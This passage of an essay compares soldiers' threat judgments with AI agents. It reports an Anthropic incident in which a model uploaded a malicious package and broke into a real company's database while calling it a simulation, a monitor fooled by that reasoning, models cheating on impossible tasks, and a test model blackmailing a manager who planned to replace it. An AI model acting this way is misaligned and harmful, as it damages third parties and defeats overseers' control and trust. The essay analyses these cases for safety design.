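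In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the evidence had been too weak to show that the system was real. They showed each output the model had received from its tools to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to classify the outputs as coming from a real system. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but discounted them while working on the task.

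An understandable starting assumption, like that of the soldiers in Kunar, may partly explain this, since the instructions had described a simulation. But when the researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often and still carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It had also noted several times during the incident that its next step would work whether the surroundings were real or simulated. This suggests a mistaken belief was not the main cause.

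Anthropic found no single root cause but discusses several possible ones. One is that the task was impossible. When researchers recreated the exercise with no solution inside the permitted limits, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Another possible cause is that developers train models largely in simulations, which may bias them towards concluding that they are in one when unsure. The recreated exercises were also simulations, so the percentages may not predict how the models would act in a real system.

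The same pressure could affect a weapon. Suppose developers train a drone's software by rewarding it for finding missile launchers, and an army then sends the drone to an area that has none. If the software has learned to put completing its mission above almost everything else, it might classify a tractor as a launcher shortly before the battery runs out. It could make this error without feeling fear, and even if its d′ on a calm test were excellent. Testers would have to include missions on which the correct result is to find nothing and return.

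A rule modelled on the presumption of civilian status would help with AI agents. An agent that is unsure whether its surroundings are real should treat them as real. This will sometimes make it too careful in an exercise, but the testers would at least learn how it behaves when it is careful.

Developers can also train for such cases. Anthropic describes tasks that researchers deliberately made impossible, where the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone. In its tests, more training of this general kind reduced biased reasoning. In one set of programming scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in about 60% of runs, while Claude Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Improved training may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic had also changed other things.

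The incidents also show how a checker can repeat an agent's mistake. An automated monitor that read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the monitor accepted the claim in that reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. The troops at Uruzgan were misled in much the same way by the drone crew's account. Whoever checks an agent should look at the evidence before reading the agent's explanation of it.

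### States that work like emotions

The claim that machines have no emotions has become less simple. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked on other tasks.

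In programming tasks with impossible requirements, the pattern for "desperate" grew stronger after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. Artificially strengthening this pattern increased cheating, while strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it. Sometimes the model's written reasoning stayed composed even as the "desperate" pattern led it to cheat, so a person reading the text would have noticed nothing.

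The researchers also tested the model in a fictional office, where it learns that a manager who plans to replace it is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it, but weakening "nervous" also raised it. The last result complicates the case for fearless machines, because whatever corresponds to nervousness in a model may also make it hesitate before doing harm, much as unpredictable shocks helped people hold back.

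As Anthropic stresses, none of this shows that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) also asks what it would take for these patterns to serve the same functions as human emotions. An army choosing a weapon can leave both questions open, because a pattern that changes the model's behavior is a problem either way.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), a small experiment, measured the effect with the same two numbers used for soldiers. Zhou had a model judge from photographs whether earthquake-damaged buildings were unsafe, then added an internal pattern associated with fear.

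| | Without the fear pattern | With the fear pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe buildings flagged, of 37 | 10 (27.0%) | 28 (75.7%) |
| Other buildings wrongly flagged, of 28 | 0 | About 10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| Threshold (c) | 1.35 | −0.16 |

The number of buildings wrongly flagged with the fear pattern is calculated from Zhou's other figures. The pattern made the model much more likely to report danger and, if anything, slightly worse at recognising it. Similarly, the police officers shot more surrendering suspects when a cannon threatened them. A pattern for happiness and a random pattern had no significant effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result.

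A lower threshold may improve building inspections, because a missed hazard can kill people and a false alarm leads to another visit. The same shift could kill civilians in a weapon that flags threats. However, Zhou tested one small model on 65 buildings, and nobody has shown that a battlefield would activate such a pattern strongly enough to matter.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary situations have weaker effects than direct changes to a model's internal activity. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine an emotional scene and then play a card game in which they had to learn which decks lose money. Emotion did not significantly change their choices on average. In some combinations of model and agent design, anger made them respond less to losses, the most worrying result for an agent meant to learn from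 its mistakes. The models were fairly small, and the card game involved no harm to anyone.

### Where the comparison with soldiers breaks down

Soldiers who wait for more evidence before firing can be killed, but for most AI agents waiting only causes a delay. If an agent pauses before deleting a database, the company loses only a few minutes, so developers have less excuse than a frightened soldier for letting an agent act on weak evidence. Some agents, such as one that dispatches ambulances, are exceptions because people can die while they wait. Their designers, like an army, have to weigh the risk of acting wrongly against the risk of acting too late.

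The tasks also differ in what counts as a correct decision. An autonomous weapon must distinguish lawful human targets from protected people. Most AI agents have no lawful human targets, so they must distinguish actions that harm people from actions that don't. This is simpler in principle but covers far more situations. For example, an agent with access to a company's network might harm someone through a medical record, a payment or a door lock.

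Limits on where the agent can act reduce that range. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also reports that none of the instructions stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. A company can give an agent a short list of systems it may change, just as the Red Cross wants armies to limit where and for how long a weapon operates. Isolation protects people even if the agent's recognition is poor. But an agent that can reach nothing important is less useful, so companies will be tempted to relax the limits.

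Human performance is a poor standard for judging many AI agents because nobody has measured how well people do the same work. The evidence on soldiers has large gaps, but few employers even record how often a tired system administrator shuts down the wrong machine, let alone how often one catches the mistake in time. The performance of drivers and doctors is better documented. For other work, a developer who claims that an agent is safer than a person would first have to test people on the same tasks.

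Even then, the average human error rate could be the wrong limit. A company may replace 100 administrators with copies of one agent that all make the same mistake, or give the agent so much more work that it causes more total harm despite a lower error rate.
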